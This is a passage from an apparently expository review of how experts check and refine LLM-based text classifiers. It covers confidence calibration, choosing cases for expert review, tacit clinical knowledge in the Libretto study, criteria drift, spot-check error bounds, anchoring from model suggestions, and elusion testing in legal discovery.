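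One of these models, Qwen3-4B, classified 86 per cent of the articles correctly. Xie and colleagues sorted its answers by confidence and split them into ten equal groups. In the least confident group, 47 per cent of the answers were wrong, and this group contained about a third of all the errors. An expert who reviewed this group would find over three times as many errors as in a random tenth of the articles. But the other two-thirds of the errors were in groups whose average confidence rounded to 1.000.

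Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training, which rewards a model for good answers and pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. When they trained Qwen3-4B further on examples with correct answers, its average AUROC over seven tasks rose from 0.81 to 0.88, and its confidence came much closer to its accuracy. A specialist cannot do this extra training without an engineer. A simpler improvement is to divide the probability of the chosen label by the total for all the permitted labels. If "helmet" has a probability of 0.60, "no helmet" 0.15 and "cannot determine" 0.05, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other wordings, the corrected confidence is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. On the news task, this correction raised one model's AUROC from 0.43, which is worse than chance, to 0.72, and raised the other four models' by 0.01 to 0.09.

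Many specialists cannot get token probabilities, for instance because they work in a chat window. They can ask the model to state its confidence instead, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two measures are not interchangeable. A model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors in Meijer's (2026) master's thesis, *How can a human-in-the-loop feedback mechanism improve the accuracy and reliability*, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on extracting the main diagnosis from hospital discharge summaries. The model gave 88 per cent of its answers a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, but only 74 per cent of those were correct. The least confident tenth of answers contained about 13 per cent of the errors, compared with an expected 10 per cent in a random tenth. Some of these apparent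 errors may have come from the reference labels, which were billing codes. Meijer judged about 10 per cent of the labels wrong, vague or a product of billing rules. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, GPT-4o mini gave 94 per cent of its worst errors with high stated confidence, though the task there was explaining scans to patients, not classification.

None of these tests covers the strongest current models, and a specialist cannot assume that a given model's confidence is more or less reliable than that of the models tested. Published evaluations seldom help, because only a minority of the healthcare studies covered by the scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* reported calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

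### Learning from past corrections

An expert's corrections can show where further errors are likely. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used such corrections to check how GPT-5-mini divided cancer treatment into numbered stages, called lines of therapy. Each time a patient's drugs changed, the model had to decide whether a new line had begun.

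The 136 patients, all with multiple myeloma, had 780 such changes, and the model got 56 wrong. The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63 per cent of the changes but produced only three errors. The model got eight of 17 changes wrong when a particular two-drug combination stopped and then resumed, because the record often doesn't show whether the patient had a planned break or a relapse.

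The method groups similar changes and estimates how likely the model's decision is to be wrong:

error probability = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of comparable decisions clinicians have already reviewed, e is how many of those they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide such cases. Suppose π is 0.5 and clinicians have overturned four of six decisions. The estimate is (4 + 2)/10, or 0.6, so the confidence is 0.4. The starting estimate counts less as clinicians review more decisions. A patient's score is the product of the confidences for all of that patient's changes, and clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores.

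Oni and colleagues simulated the review using decisions that clinicians had made for an earlier study. They counted how many patients clinicians would need to review before no more than 5 per cent of the group still had an error:

| Order of review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on corrections first | 44.6% |
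| Only patients with errors (ideal) | 29.8% |

Choosing cases by the model's stated confidence was still much better than choosing at random, although the model rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 96 per cent of its decisions. Multiplying the scores together put patients with long treatment histories first, and a long history offers more chances for an error.

A physician who had overturned several "helmet" labels on notes containing "ns" would soon see more such notes, even if the model was confident in its labels. The method needs a sensible way to group similar notes, and the first error of each kind has to be found some other way. The simulation covered only one dataset, and clinicians had to review nearly half the patients even with the best practical method.

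### Other signals of error

The evidence a model gives for its label could also help select cases for review. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement via Knowledge Alignment*, Kuiper had a model screen research abstracts for a review of migraine trials and list the words that supported each decision. Another call to the model checked whether these words covered the review's inclusion criteria, such as a placebo control. Without this check, average recall fell from 0.962 to 0.861 and varied far more between runs. Kuiper used the check to help rewrite the prompt automatically, but a tool could also use it to show experts confident labels that lack support.

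Software with access to a model's internals can look for signs of error before they reach the output. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) trained small programs called probes to do this for questions about financial documents. When reviewers could check 20 per cent of the answers, choosing them with probes caught 7.5 percentage points more of one model's errors than choosing them by the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. For another model, the difference was 12 points. Commercial services generally don't give users this access.

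A tool can also run several models and show the expert the notes on which they disagree. In their tutoring project, He and colleagues chose cases this way, but they compared only ways of consulting the experts, not ways of choosing cases. Disagreement can expose an error that one model makes with full confidence, but not one that all the models share. Models trained on much the same text may well misread "helmet ns" in the same way.

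Diversity sampling selects for variety instead of difficulty. The software groups texts with similar meanings and picks some from every group, so the expert doesn't see the same kind of case 30 times. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) criticises an earlier method for putting the most uncertain tasks first, since that method would use its whole budget on the hardest ones.

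The two approaches also work together. *ALTO* (2026), a project that labelled online abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, chose its first batch for diversity and later batches for both diversity and uncertainty. In one experiment in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9 per cent with random choice, 63.4 with least-confidence sampling and 64.6 with a method that also considered diversity. These gains are small and may not carry over to rewriting a prompt, because they come from models trained on the chosen labels.

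The choice of cases may matter even less for some purposes. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied 37 labelling tasks from social science and asked whether researchers would reach the right statistical conclusions. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by low stated confidence, or with a program that predicted the model's errors. The selection method made only a minor difference compared with how they then used the human labels.

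### Mixing in random cases

Reviewing random cases is the simplest protection against confident errors, because any note can be selected, whatever its score. The error-predicting method that Baumann and colleagues tested chose 10 per cent of its cases this way. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a larger share. Two experts reviewed the 40 lowest-confidence items extracted from clinical trial protocols and 24 random ones, and confirmed 35 of the 40 and all of the 24. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because 24 random items would contain no errors about three times in ten even if one item in twenty were wrong.

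Another option is to sample cases from every level of risk. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) did this with translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, that software had ranked by risk. It estimated that the riskiest fifth contained only 40 per cent of the major errors, though a panel of language models, not human experts, had identified them.

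Random cases are much more likely to include the classifier's mistakes if the tool draws them separately from each category. Suppose 2 per cent of all notes contain "helmet ns" and the classifier confidently labels every one of them "helmet". Ten notes drawn from the whole collection have only an 18 per cent chance of including one. If the classifier labels 12 per cent of all notes "helmet", as in the invented table earlier, one in six of those labels is wrong, and ten random notes from that category have an 84 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. Sampling by category works poorly for patients whom the classifier has wrongly placed under "cannot determine", because that category is so large.

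SamplEase could therefore keep its 30 labels per round but choose, for example, five of the ten notes in each category at random. The physician would see fewer borderline notes, so the prompt might improve more slowly. Nobody appears to have tested this split on a prompt-based classifier. The random notes would also help measure accuracy, which cannot be measured using only notes chosen for their difficulty.

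## Why expert judgement is hard to turn into instructions

When a well-chosen note shows the physician a mistake, the physician must explain it in a form that the model can apply to other notes. The argument's second premise is that experts can do this. For "helmet ns", a one-sentence explanation is enough. The most detailed evidence on harder questions comes from the cancer researchers who worked with Libretto.

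### Fourteen tasks in cancer research

Sivaraman and colleagues developed Libretto over eight months with seven physicians and two clinical data analysts from seven research teams. The teams wanted to extract facts such as cancer stage from the notes of thousands of patients, some of whom had hundreds of notes.

A Libretto user first browses the patients and their notes to check that the selection makes sense. The user then writes a specification, runs it and inspects the results patient by patient, with the supporting phrases highlighted. The specification consists of a prompt with the overall instructions, a schema that describes the fields to extract, and examples that pair an invented note with the correct output. LangExtract, an open-source toolkit from Google, splits long notes into chunks and sends them to the language model, GPT-5 mini in this project. Extraction is broader than classification,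 because an answer can be a date or a sentence, but it depends on a specification in the same way.

Two of the fourteen tasks went smoothly: listing patients' signs of neurofibromatosis, a genetic disorder that causes tumours on nerves, and finding out what had kept patients from having a colonoscopy. The other twelve met barriers. In four, the teams overcame the barriers by changing the instructions, although one fix worked only partly. In four more, they worked around the barriers, for instance by selecting fewer patients or deleting duplicates afterwards. The remaining four, which concerned the stage, spread or recurrence of cancer, still had unsolved problems at the end.

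The clinicians had expected almost the reverse. One physician thought cancer stage would be simple because "I know where to look", and expected questions that require inference, such as why a doctor chose a treatment, to be among the hardest. But the model did well on open questions. For example, it inferred from one patient's listed address that temporary housing was a barrier to scheduling a colonoscopy. Unlike a free-text answer, which only has to be true and relevant, a cancer stage also has to fit the study's definition, much of which the clinicians knew but had not written down.

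### What the clinicians left unsaid

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without having put it into words, and sometimes without being able to. In the Libretto projects, much of it concerned which notes to trust. One researcher took the date of diagnosis from pathology reports and never from a clinician's note, which might be inaccurate. Another found two conflicting stages in a single pathology report and trusted the one in the diagnostics section over the one in the clinical history. The team told the model to use only the diagnostics section, but not every report has one. The latest note often contains everything a researcher needs, but doctors copy text forward from older notes, so it can repeat old errors.

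Libretto originally let users select notes with a database query. Most users could not read or edit the query, and even the engineers often failed to express the clinicians' sense of reliability in it.

Experts can easily explain some of this knowledge when asked. For example, performance status, a measure of how well a patient is functioning, is often missing from the record. One physician teaches students to estimate it by checking the most recent notes for signs such as a walking aid or a nursing home, and a prompt could include the same cues. Another researcher had to "pick up on a vibe" when the notes left out the reason for a treatment, and it is less clear how a prompt could describe that.

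Questions whose answers change over time were also difficult. A patient may have stage II cancer at diagnosis and stage IV two years later, so "What stage is the cancer?" has two correct answers. One physician wanted both the stage at diagnosis and the stage at the latest visit. Sivaraman and colleagues could not get the model to distinguish the two and had to sort the extracted stages afterwards with code. Another team wanted the stage before treatment, which required first finding the treatment date.

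Recurrence was even harder, because the evidence for it may be a biopsy, a scan or a clinician's remark. To find the first date of recurrence, a researcher compares these sources and separates suspected recurrences from confirmed ones. LangExtract reads each chunk separately and returns a list of findings without weighing them against each other. The researchers also had to decide whether cancer that spreads to a new organ counts as a recurrence, and they chose to count only cancer that returns to its original site.

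Experts also left out instructions that no human assistant would have needed. One physician's first prompt for tumour information produced over 300 extractions for a single patient, most of them repeats. When a team asked whether patients had received further therapy after surgery, the model gave answers even for chunks of text that had nothing to do with therapy, until the team told it to return nothing when there was no evidence.

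Sivaraman and colleagues saw no hallucinations (invented facts) in any of the seven projects, though they may have missed a few because they did not check the output against independent human labels. The failures they did find were problems of definition, in which the model reported things that were in the notes but were not what the researcher wanted.

These problems are partly due to the software. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and a stronger one that read the whole record at once would probably produce fewer duplicates and find the treatment date by itself. Even that model could not work out whether a particular study counts spread to the liver as a recurrence, because the researchers have to decide that. Helmet notes are easier, since each is short and often the only record. But if a triage nurse writes "no helmet" and the physician writes "helmeted", the same question of which note to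 believe comes up.

### Specifications that experts did not write

Libretto's users could edit every part of a specification, but several avoided the schema and the examples because they found them confusing. They preferred the Generate button, which has a language model write all three parts from a short request. Sometimes this worked on the first try, as when one physician typed a single sentence asking for two genetic markers and got a specification that needed no changes.

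Later corrections were harder because the generated text repeated the same instructions in the prompt, the schema and the examples, so changing the prompt left the old version in the other two. After noticing this, the physician stopped editing by hand and used the button for every change, only "eyeballing" the result to check that it looked reasonable. This is a sensible way for a busy person to work, but it means that the task is defined by a model's guess at what the expert meant, which the expert has only skimmed.

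The tutoring project of He and colleagues suggests that such a check may add little. With the experts' first codebook, the models' labels matched the experts' 53.4 per cent of the time. After a language model rewrote the codebook without any expert input, they matched 53.1 per cent of the time. After the experts reviewed and edited part of the rewrite, the figure was between 52.0 and 53.7 per cent, depending on what happened to the categories they had not reviewed. The model that rewrote the codebook had information about where other models disagreed, but not about which side the experts would take. The comparison with the more successful methods is not quite fair, because the experts spent under an hour each on reviewing, compared with about three hours each on answering questions or on labelling with reasons.

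Sivaraman and colleagues also tried replacing the three-part specification with a structured form, in which clinicians list the variables to extract and add free text only where necessary. This was closer to how the clinicians thought about the work, and one said it helped to know what to include. But they expected to have a model fill in the form too. "I like that it decides for me," said the physician who had been eyeballing the earlier specifications. The form was also less flexible and took more effort to fill in. A field labelled "stage" may remind a physician to define the term, but the physician still has to choose between the stage at diagnosis and the current stage.

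### Criteria that change as the expert reads

Even an expert who writes a careful definition may not keep to it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for how people revise their criteria as they look at a model's output. In its study, nine developers used a tool, EvalGen, to build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen searched for checks that matched their marks.

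The developers added criteria when they came across a kind of mistake they had not foreseen, and they reinterpreted old ones. Two developers at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another had ruled out hashtags but had not considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this developer said. The developers had to judge outputs to find their criteria, even though judging already required criteria.

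The developers had at most 40 minutes to use the tool. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that the criteria might not settle even with more time, because people adapt them to the model's output, which changes with a new model or prompt. That argument seems strongest for open-ended output. It seems weaker for a helmet classifier, which has three fixed labels and notes that stay the same when the model changes. But new notes keep arriving, and some of them do not fit the rules.

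Suppose a physician has defined "helmet" as wearing a helmet at the time of the injury and has labelled 120 notes on that basis. The next note, invented here, reads:

> Fell off bike, helmet unbuckled, came off before head hit kerb.

Under the written rule, the label is "helmet". But the physician is studying whether helmets prevent head injuries, and this helmet was not on the patient's head at impact. So the physician adds a rule to answer "no helmet" if the helmet came off before the head was struck. The physician had labelled an earlier note, "helmet fell off", as "helmet", but the note does not include when it fell off, so the physician now thinks the label should be "cannot determine". A colleague who studies how many cyclists put on a helmet would want to keep the original rule.

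The physician also has to relabel any of the 120 notes that the new rule affects. Otherwise the classifier will be marked wrong for following the new rule where the reference labels still follow the old one. Something like this may have happened in the tutoring project. The two experts did not reopen agreed labels while revising their codebook, so He and colleagues tested the final codebook partly against decisions the experts had made under earlier versions. This could be one reason six months of work by two veteran teachers raised the models' agreement with them by only 4.4 percentage points.

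Reinterpretation carries a further risk, because nobody can tell from the marks alone why it happened. A developer who accepts "most" in place of "all" may have realised that the first rule was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes.

### Where written rules worked

Experts in finance had more success. In *LR-Robot*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort research papers on option pricing, the valuation of contracts to buy or sell an asset at an agreed price. The first step was to identify papers that developed or compared a pricing model. Many papers only use one for another purpose, so the experts wrote rules for the classifier to reject, for example, studies of hedging and empirical tests of market efficiency.

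The experts put a distinction into a few lines of rules, which improved the accuracy of all eleven models on 1,000 papers labelled by experts. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.68 to 0.83, and the gains across models ranged from 0.04 to 0.20. It helped that the experts could name the kinds of paper most likely to cause confusion, and that authors usually state their contribution in the abstract. The figures may be somewhat inflated, because in this method the experts revise their rules after seeing the results on a labelled sample.

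The same experts had much less success with a question about the type of pricing model, which had eight overlapping categories. The average F1 across five AI models was between 0.51 and 0.54. It rose to between 0.61 and 0.64 when Wei and colleagues asked the models to choose from 33 narrower types and then converted the answers into the eight categories. The five models mostly failed on the same papers, which suggests that those abstracts were ambiguous or fell between categories.

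The narrower types could also help with criteria drift. A physician could have the classifier distinguish "helmet stayed on", "helmet came off", "helmet worn, no further detail", "no helmet" and "not mentioned", and decide later which of them count as wearing a helmet. If the definition changed, the physician could regroup the labels without running the classifier again. This works only for distinctions the physician anticipated, which in the example above did not include the unbuckled strap.

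### Questions that draw out the expert's criteria

Another remedy is to have the model interview the expert. Bohra, Verkes and colleagues (2023), in *BYOC*, short for Build Your Own Classifier, tested this on 30 people who wanted to separate important from unimportant email. Each began by writing a short description of both categories and then worked through ten of their own emails. For each email:

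1. The model asked three questions, such as whether all appointments were important or only medical ones.
2. The user answered them.
3. The model predicted a label and gave a reason.
4. The user entered the right label and corrected the reason if necessary.
5. The model rewrote the descriptions of the two categories.

Bohra and colleagues compared the finished descriptions with simpler prompts on ten further emails per person:

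| What the prompt contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own descriptions | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 71.0% |
| Labelled emails added | 74.7% |
| The user's explanations added | 74.7% |
| The questions and answers added | 76.7% |
| Only the descriptions written jointly with the model | 90.0% |

The users' own descriptions did little better than a classifier that called every email unimportant, which would have been right about 64 per cent of the time. Users said the questions had reminded them of cases they had forgotten. But the questions and answers helped little when Bohra and colleagues simply pasted them into the prompt. Most of the improvement came when the model condensed them into a general description.

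The size of the gain should be treated with caution. Users labelled the test emails after building the classifier, when the questions had already changed how they thought about their email, which would have put their original descriptions at a disadvantage. Each person was also the sole authority on what was important, whereas a physician has to apply a definition that colleagues accept. Ten emails are also unlikely to include rare cases. Bohra and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions will omit a feature if it does not occur in the training emails and the user does not think of it.

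The 2023 models are out of date, but the tutoring project tried the same idea with a recent model and got a smaller benefit. Its experts answered without seeing the transcripts, whereas users in the email study were looking at a particular message. That fits the developer's remark about needing to see a case first.

### Teaching other people the expert's criteria

Specialists often leave the labelling to research assistants, who have to learn the specialists' criteria before they can pass them on to a model. *AnnotateThis*, a study presented at NeurIPS in 2025, examined this situation by having research assistants write instructions for GPT-4o mini to detect social media posts that expressed pessimism about efforts to limit climate change. A tool showed the assistants the model's labels, its explanations and how consistent the labels were between runs, and they revised their instructions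 in response.

In the first of two experiments, the assistants had a lot of room to interpret "pessimism" for themselves. In the second, domain experts gave them more guidance, which *AnnotateThis* calls expert scaffolding. The table shows how the scores changed during each experiment.

| | Little expert guidance | More expert guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model using the assistants' instructions: accuracy | +0.137 | +0.185 |
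| Model using the assistants' instructions: F1 | +0.106 | +0.108 |
| Assistants' own labels against the experts': accuracy | −0.020 | +0.036 |
| Assistants' own labels against the experts': F1 | −0.034 | +0.019 |

The assistants wrote better instructions in both experiments, but without much guidance their own labels moved slightly away from the experts'. They were getting better at telling the model what they meant by pessimism, though their meaning differed somewhat from the experts'. With guidance, the model's accuracy against the experts' labels rose by 0.117 and its F1 by 0.082. The assistants' instructions in the second experiment also outperformed those from an automatic prompt-writing method, by 0.234 in accuracy and 0.147 in F1.

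The changes in the assistants' own labels are small, and the two experiments may have differed in more than the guidance. The assistants were not specialists, so these results do not show that specialists can write down what they know. They suggest that someone who refines a prompt with only the model's output for feedback can become more precise about the wrong definition. In an experiment that He and colleagues cite, 20 people revised prompts without reference labels to measure their progress, and only nine had improved the model's accuracy after four or more rounds.

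### Settling a definition as a team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team wanted a second language model to score the chatbot's replies against written criteria. This second model is in effect a classifier whose categories are scores, and the criteria are its specification.

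The three developers drafted criteria from advice they found online, but these were too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the model's scores with their own opinions of the same replies, and tried out the chatbot. When they disagreed with a score, they reworded the criterion, adjusted the scale or added context.

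These edits remained minor, partly because the experts could not see their effects. One asked to make changes live and see the scores change, as users of Puffin and Attune can. Several also found the task confusing. They were supposed to improve the criteria a model used to judge a chatbot, but they kept judging the chatbot instead. One expert wanted to see the criteria beforehand because it took time to connect them with experience from work.

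Afterwards the team asked experts to score whole conversations against the criteria. This was so tedious that the developers took it over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would decide. They also reviewed which criteria were worth keeping. The technical lead suspected that a criterion was unimportant if nearly every reply got a perfect score on it. Such a criterion does little to help tell two models apart, which was one of the team's aims, but a teaching expert might still consider it essential. Szymanski and colleagues recommend regular expert reviews throughout a project, so that experts keep some influence over how a team uses their contributions.

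## Knowing when the classifier is good enough

Once the experts have agreed on a definition and the specification seems to work, someone has to decide whether the classifier is ready for the whole collection. The argument's third premise is that the expert can judge this. Most of the cancer researchers who used Libretto had reviewed charts by hand, and they found it easy to verify a single answer by jumping to the passage it came from, but that does not show that they could judge thousands of answers.

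One researcher told Sivaraman and colleagues, "I basically will do 5 at a time", and described revising the prompt until the answers were right before running 100. This finds mistakes quickly, but it did not give the researchers an accuracy figure, and some found it hard to tell when to stop revising.

### What a clean spot check proves

Let p be the share of all notes that the classifier gets wrong. The probability that n randomly chosen notes contain no mistakes is (1 − p)^n. A clean check makes high values of p implausible, and the usual cut-off is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

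p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table gives this limit for several sample sizes, along with the corresponding limit when the expert finds one mistake.

| Random notes checked | Highest plausible error rate, no mistakes found | Highest plausible error rate, one mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If a check of five notes finds no errors, the classifier could therefore still be getting nearly half of all notes wrong. For a larger sample of n notes with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. Medical researchers have known this for decades. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a 1983 article on this by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

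The routine is even weaker than the table suggests, because the researcher repeats it until a batch has no errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20 per cent of notes and revising it doesn't help. It will classify all five notes in a random batch correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Over five rounds with fresh notes, the chance of at least one batch without errors is 86 per cent.

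Running the prompt on 100 more patients adds no evidence of its accuracy unless someone checks the results. If the researcher checked 100 new, randomly chosen patients and found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 3 per cent, which is good enough for many purposes.

### Rare categories

A classifier can have a low error rate and still be useless for a rare category. If 2 per cent of notes describe self-harm, a classifier that never assigns that label is right 98 per cent of the time. A random sample of 200 notes contains about four that describe self-harm. A classifier that finds all four has a measured recall of 1.00, but its true recall could plausibly be as low as 0.47. If it finds three of the four, the 95 per cent confidence interval for recall runs from 0.19 to 0.99.

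The simplest remedy is a bigger sample, but finding 50 self-harm cases would mean reading about 2,500 random notes. Sampling the accepted and rejected notes separately requires less reading. Suppose a classifier labels 200 of 10,000 notes as self-harm. A physician checks 100 of these and finds that 90 are right, which suggests 180 true cases among the 200. The physician also reads 400 of the 9,800 rejected notes and finds two cases, which suggests that the classifier missed about 49. The estimated recall is 180/(180 + 49), or 0.79. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only two missed cases. The classifier could plausibly have missed anywhere from 6 to 175 cases, so the recall could be between 0.51 and 0.97.

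*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, audited 207 of the records that a model had excluded and found one mistake. This suggests about nine missed records among the 1,860 left unchecked, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to about 50. The review calculated that nine missed records would mean roughly four missing studies, because about half the records that reached the full-text stage had qualified. At worst, four more studies would turn one narrow majority, 42 of 83, into a minority, but they would not change the main findings. An expert has to work out how missed records would affect the results to judge whether a classifier is good enough, because the same recall may be fine for one purpose and unacceptable for another.

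Missed cases stay hidden unless someone checks the rejected records. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) retrieved the full text of a record only if at least one of four screening workflows had accepted it. A later run with GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 209 records that all four had rejected. On a second look, two of the 13 deserved a full reading.

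### Cases that cannot measure accuracy

The formulas above assume that the expert picks notes at random. If the expert instead checks notes on which the classifier has low confidence, as in SamplEase, the classifier will look worse than it is, because it makes more errors on those notes.

Similarly, when experts choose the cases themselves, nobody can convert the number of failures into an error rate for the whole collection, because the experts went looking for failures. One Libretto user, for example, wanted to test the classifier on a patient whose cancer had progressed from stage II to stage IV. Sivaraman and colleagues think clinicians could be very good at finding failures this way if tools helped them search for such patients.

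Notes that the expert has used to fix the prompt have the opposite bias, making the classifier look more accurate than it is. If the prompt contains a sentence about "helmet ns" because the physician saw that phrase in note 14, the classifier's success on note 14 is weak evidence that it will work on other notes. Choosing the best of several models by testing them on the same notes has a similar effect.

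Wei and colleagues' method uses one labelled sample for revision, model choice and testing, and their option-pricing project illustrates the danger. The experts placed 417 of 1,000 randomly chosen papers (42 per cent) in the category of papers that develop or compare pricing models. The chosen model placed 6,766 of all 12,666 papers (53 per cent) there, and Wei and colleagues report this share. The gap is nearly twelve percentage points, of which chance would explain only about three.

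Part of the gap exists because the model wrongly included more papers than it missed. Its accuracy of 0.84 and F1 of 0.82 imply about 117 wrong inclusions and 47 misses in the sample, a difference that accounts for seven points. The rest may exist because the rules suited the sample better than they suited the other papers.

### Reference labels made with the model's help

Because labelling a fresh sample by hand is tedious, a team may let the model label it first and have people correct the result. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels. They recruited 410 people through an online work platform and collected over 7,000 annotations. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from New York conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination. There were 20 possible labels, such as "Employers" for people whose workplace had influenced their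 health decisions.

Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt on average without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on questions that tested basic understanding.

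A majority of the annotators chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and between 81 and 87 per cent when they did, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Annotators accepted most of the suggestions even when told that AI had made them. When the answers were already highlighted, all five annotators agreed on 38 per cent of GPT-4's labels, up from 8 per cent.

The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those made with GPT-4's text suggestions. For Llama 3.1, a second model, the figures were 0.44 and 0.79. Neither model had improved, but the people who supplied the reference labels had moved towards the suggestions they were shown, an effect known as anchoring.

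This can also change what a study concludes. Unaided annotators found only four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, which made data the rarest of the three personal motives. With suggestions they found 19, and data tied for second. GPT-4 had assigned the label 12 times, so the annotators did more than copy its suggestions. Perhaps seeing the label suggested for some excerpts made them look for it in others.

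The size of the effect may not carry over to a helmet study. The annotators were paid crowdworkers without expertise in the subject, and the labels were subjective enough that unaided annotators often disagreed. A physician reading "no helmet" is much less likely to be swayed by a suggestion. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model might agree more with unaided people, so its suggestions would change fewer labels. But people may also find it harder to reject a wrong suggestion from a model that is usually right. Whatever the size of the effect, the same problem arises whenever someone grades a model against labels it helped to produce.

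### If the model was right

The suggestions may have improved the labels. With 20 labels to consider, a tired annotator can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may serve as a reminder. The two models also agreed with each other more (F1 of 0.62) than either did with the unaided annotators, but this is weak evidence because the models may make the same mistakes.

Blind adjudication could show whether the model's suggestions improve the experts' labels or only change them. A researcher would collect the excerpts on which the unaided and assisted labels differ and give them to an expert who has not seen the model's output. For each excerpt, the expert would see the two labels in random order, without knowing which was assisted, and choose the better one. If the expert preferred the assisted label in 80 of 100 disputes, the suggestions would have corrected human oversights. A count close to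 50 would mean that they had changed the labels without improving them. The expert should also label some excerpts on which the two sets agree, because both may be wrong.

Schroeder and colleagues did not include such a step, so their experiment cannot show which labels were better. Even if the assisted labels were better on average, they would be unsuitable for evaluating the model, because any wrong suggestion the annotators accepted would be scored as correct.

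### How lawyers look for missed documents

Lawyers have long dealt with this problem. In many lawsuits, each side has to search its files and hand over the relevant documents, and the other side wants assurance that little is missing. US courts have accepted software for this work since 2012, and some firms now use language models. The software is in effect a classifier with two categories, and recall is the most important measure of its performance.

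One common check is the elusion test, in which reviewers draw a random sample from the rejected documents and count how many are relevant. The idea is sound, but reviewers have a reason to find few. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, reports this among experienced barristers in an Irish lawsuit over the collapse of an insurance company. The case involved over 300 million documents and a claim of about a billion dollars. The table shows the recall of one commercial tool for six categories of document, measured by elusion tests and by a pooled test that also drew on what a second system had found.

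| Category | Pooled test | Elusion test, same reviewers | Elusion test, other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

Nine of the twelve elusion results were higher than the pooled result, and using other reviewers did not reliably help. In another category, the elusion tests gave recalls of 0.98 and 1.00. Harbison and colleagues attribute this to a vague definition, which let the reviewers justify rejecting almost everything in the sample. A physician who has spent weeks on a classifier has a similar incentive when checking its "cannot determine" pile.

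*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) proposes mixing the test documents into the ordinary review, so that reviewers judge them without knowing where they came from. A physician could do the same by having a colleague shuffle accepted and rejected notes together and hide the labels.

Measured recall also depends on who reviews the documents. In a 2026 case study, a language-model tool had a recall of 88 per cent and an older machine-learning tool had 64 per cent. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data and found the comparison unfair. The older process counted a document only if a team of junior lawyers also considered it relevant, and these lawyers had rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert accepted. Its recall against the expert's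 judgments could therefore hardly exceed 66 per cent, however good the software was. Under the same rules, the two tools performed about equally well. Cormack and Grossman developed a rival method that also did well in their analysis, but the 66 per cent limit follows directly from the junior lawyers' rejection rate.

The study also shows that even a large random sample can give an imprecise estimate of recall when few documents are relevant. The expert read 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant ones, so the 95 per cent interval for the older tool's recall ran from 52 to 75 per cent.

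American courts have not settled how much of this testing a party must disclose. In July 2026, a federal court in California declined to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates and error rates for its language-model review (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, 2026). The court wanted evidence of a specific failure first. In another case that month, the parties agreed to share their prompt logs and keep the elusion rate at or below 3 per cent (eDiscovery Today, *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, 2026).

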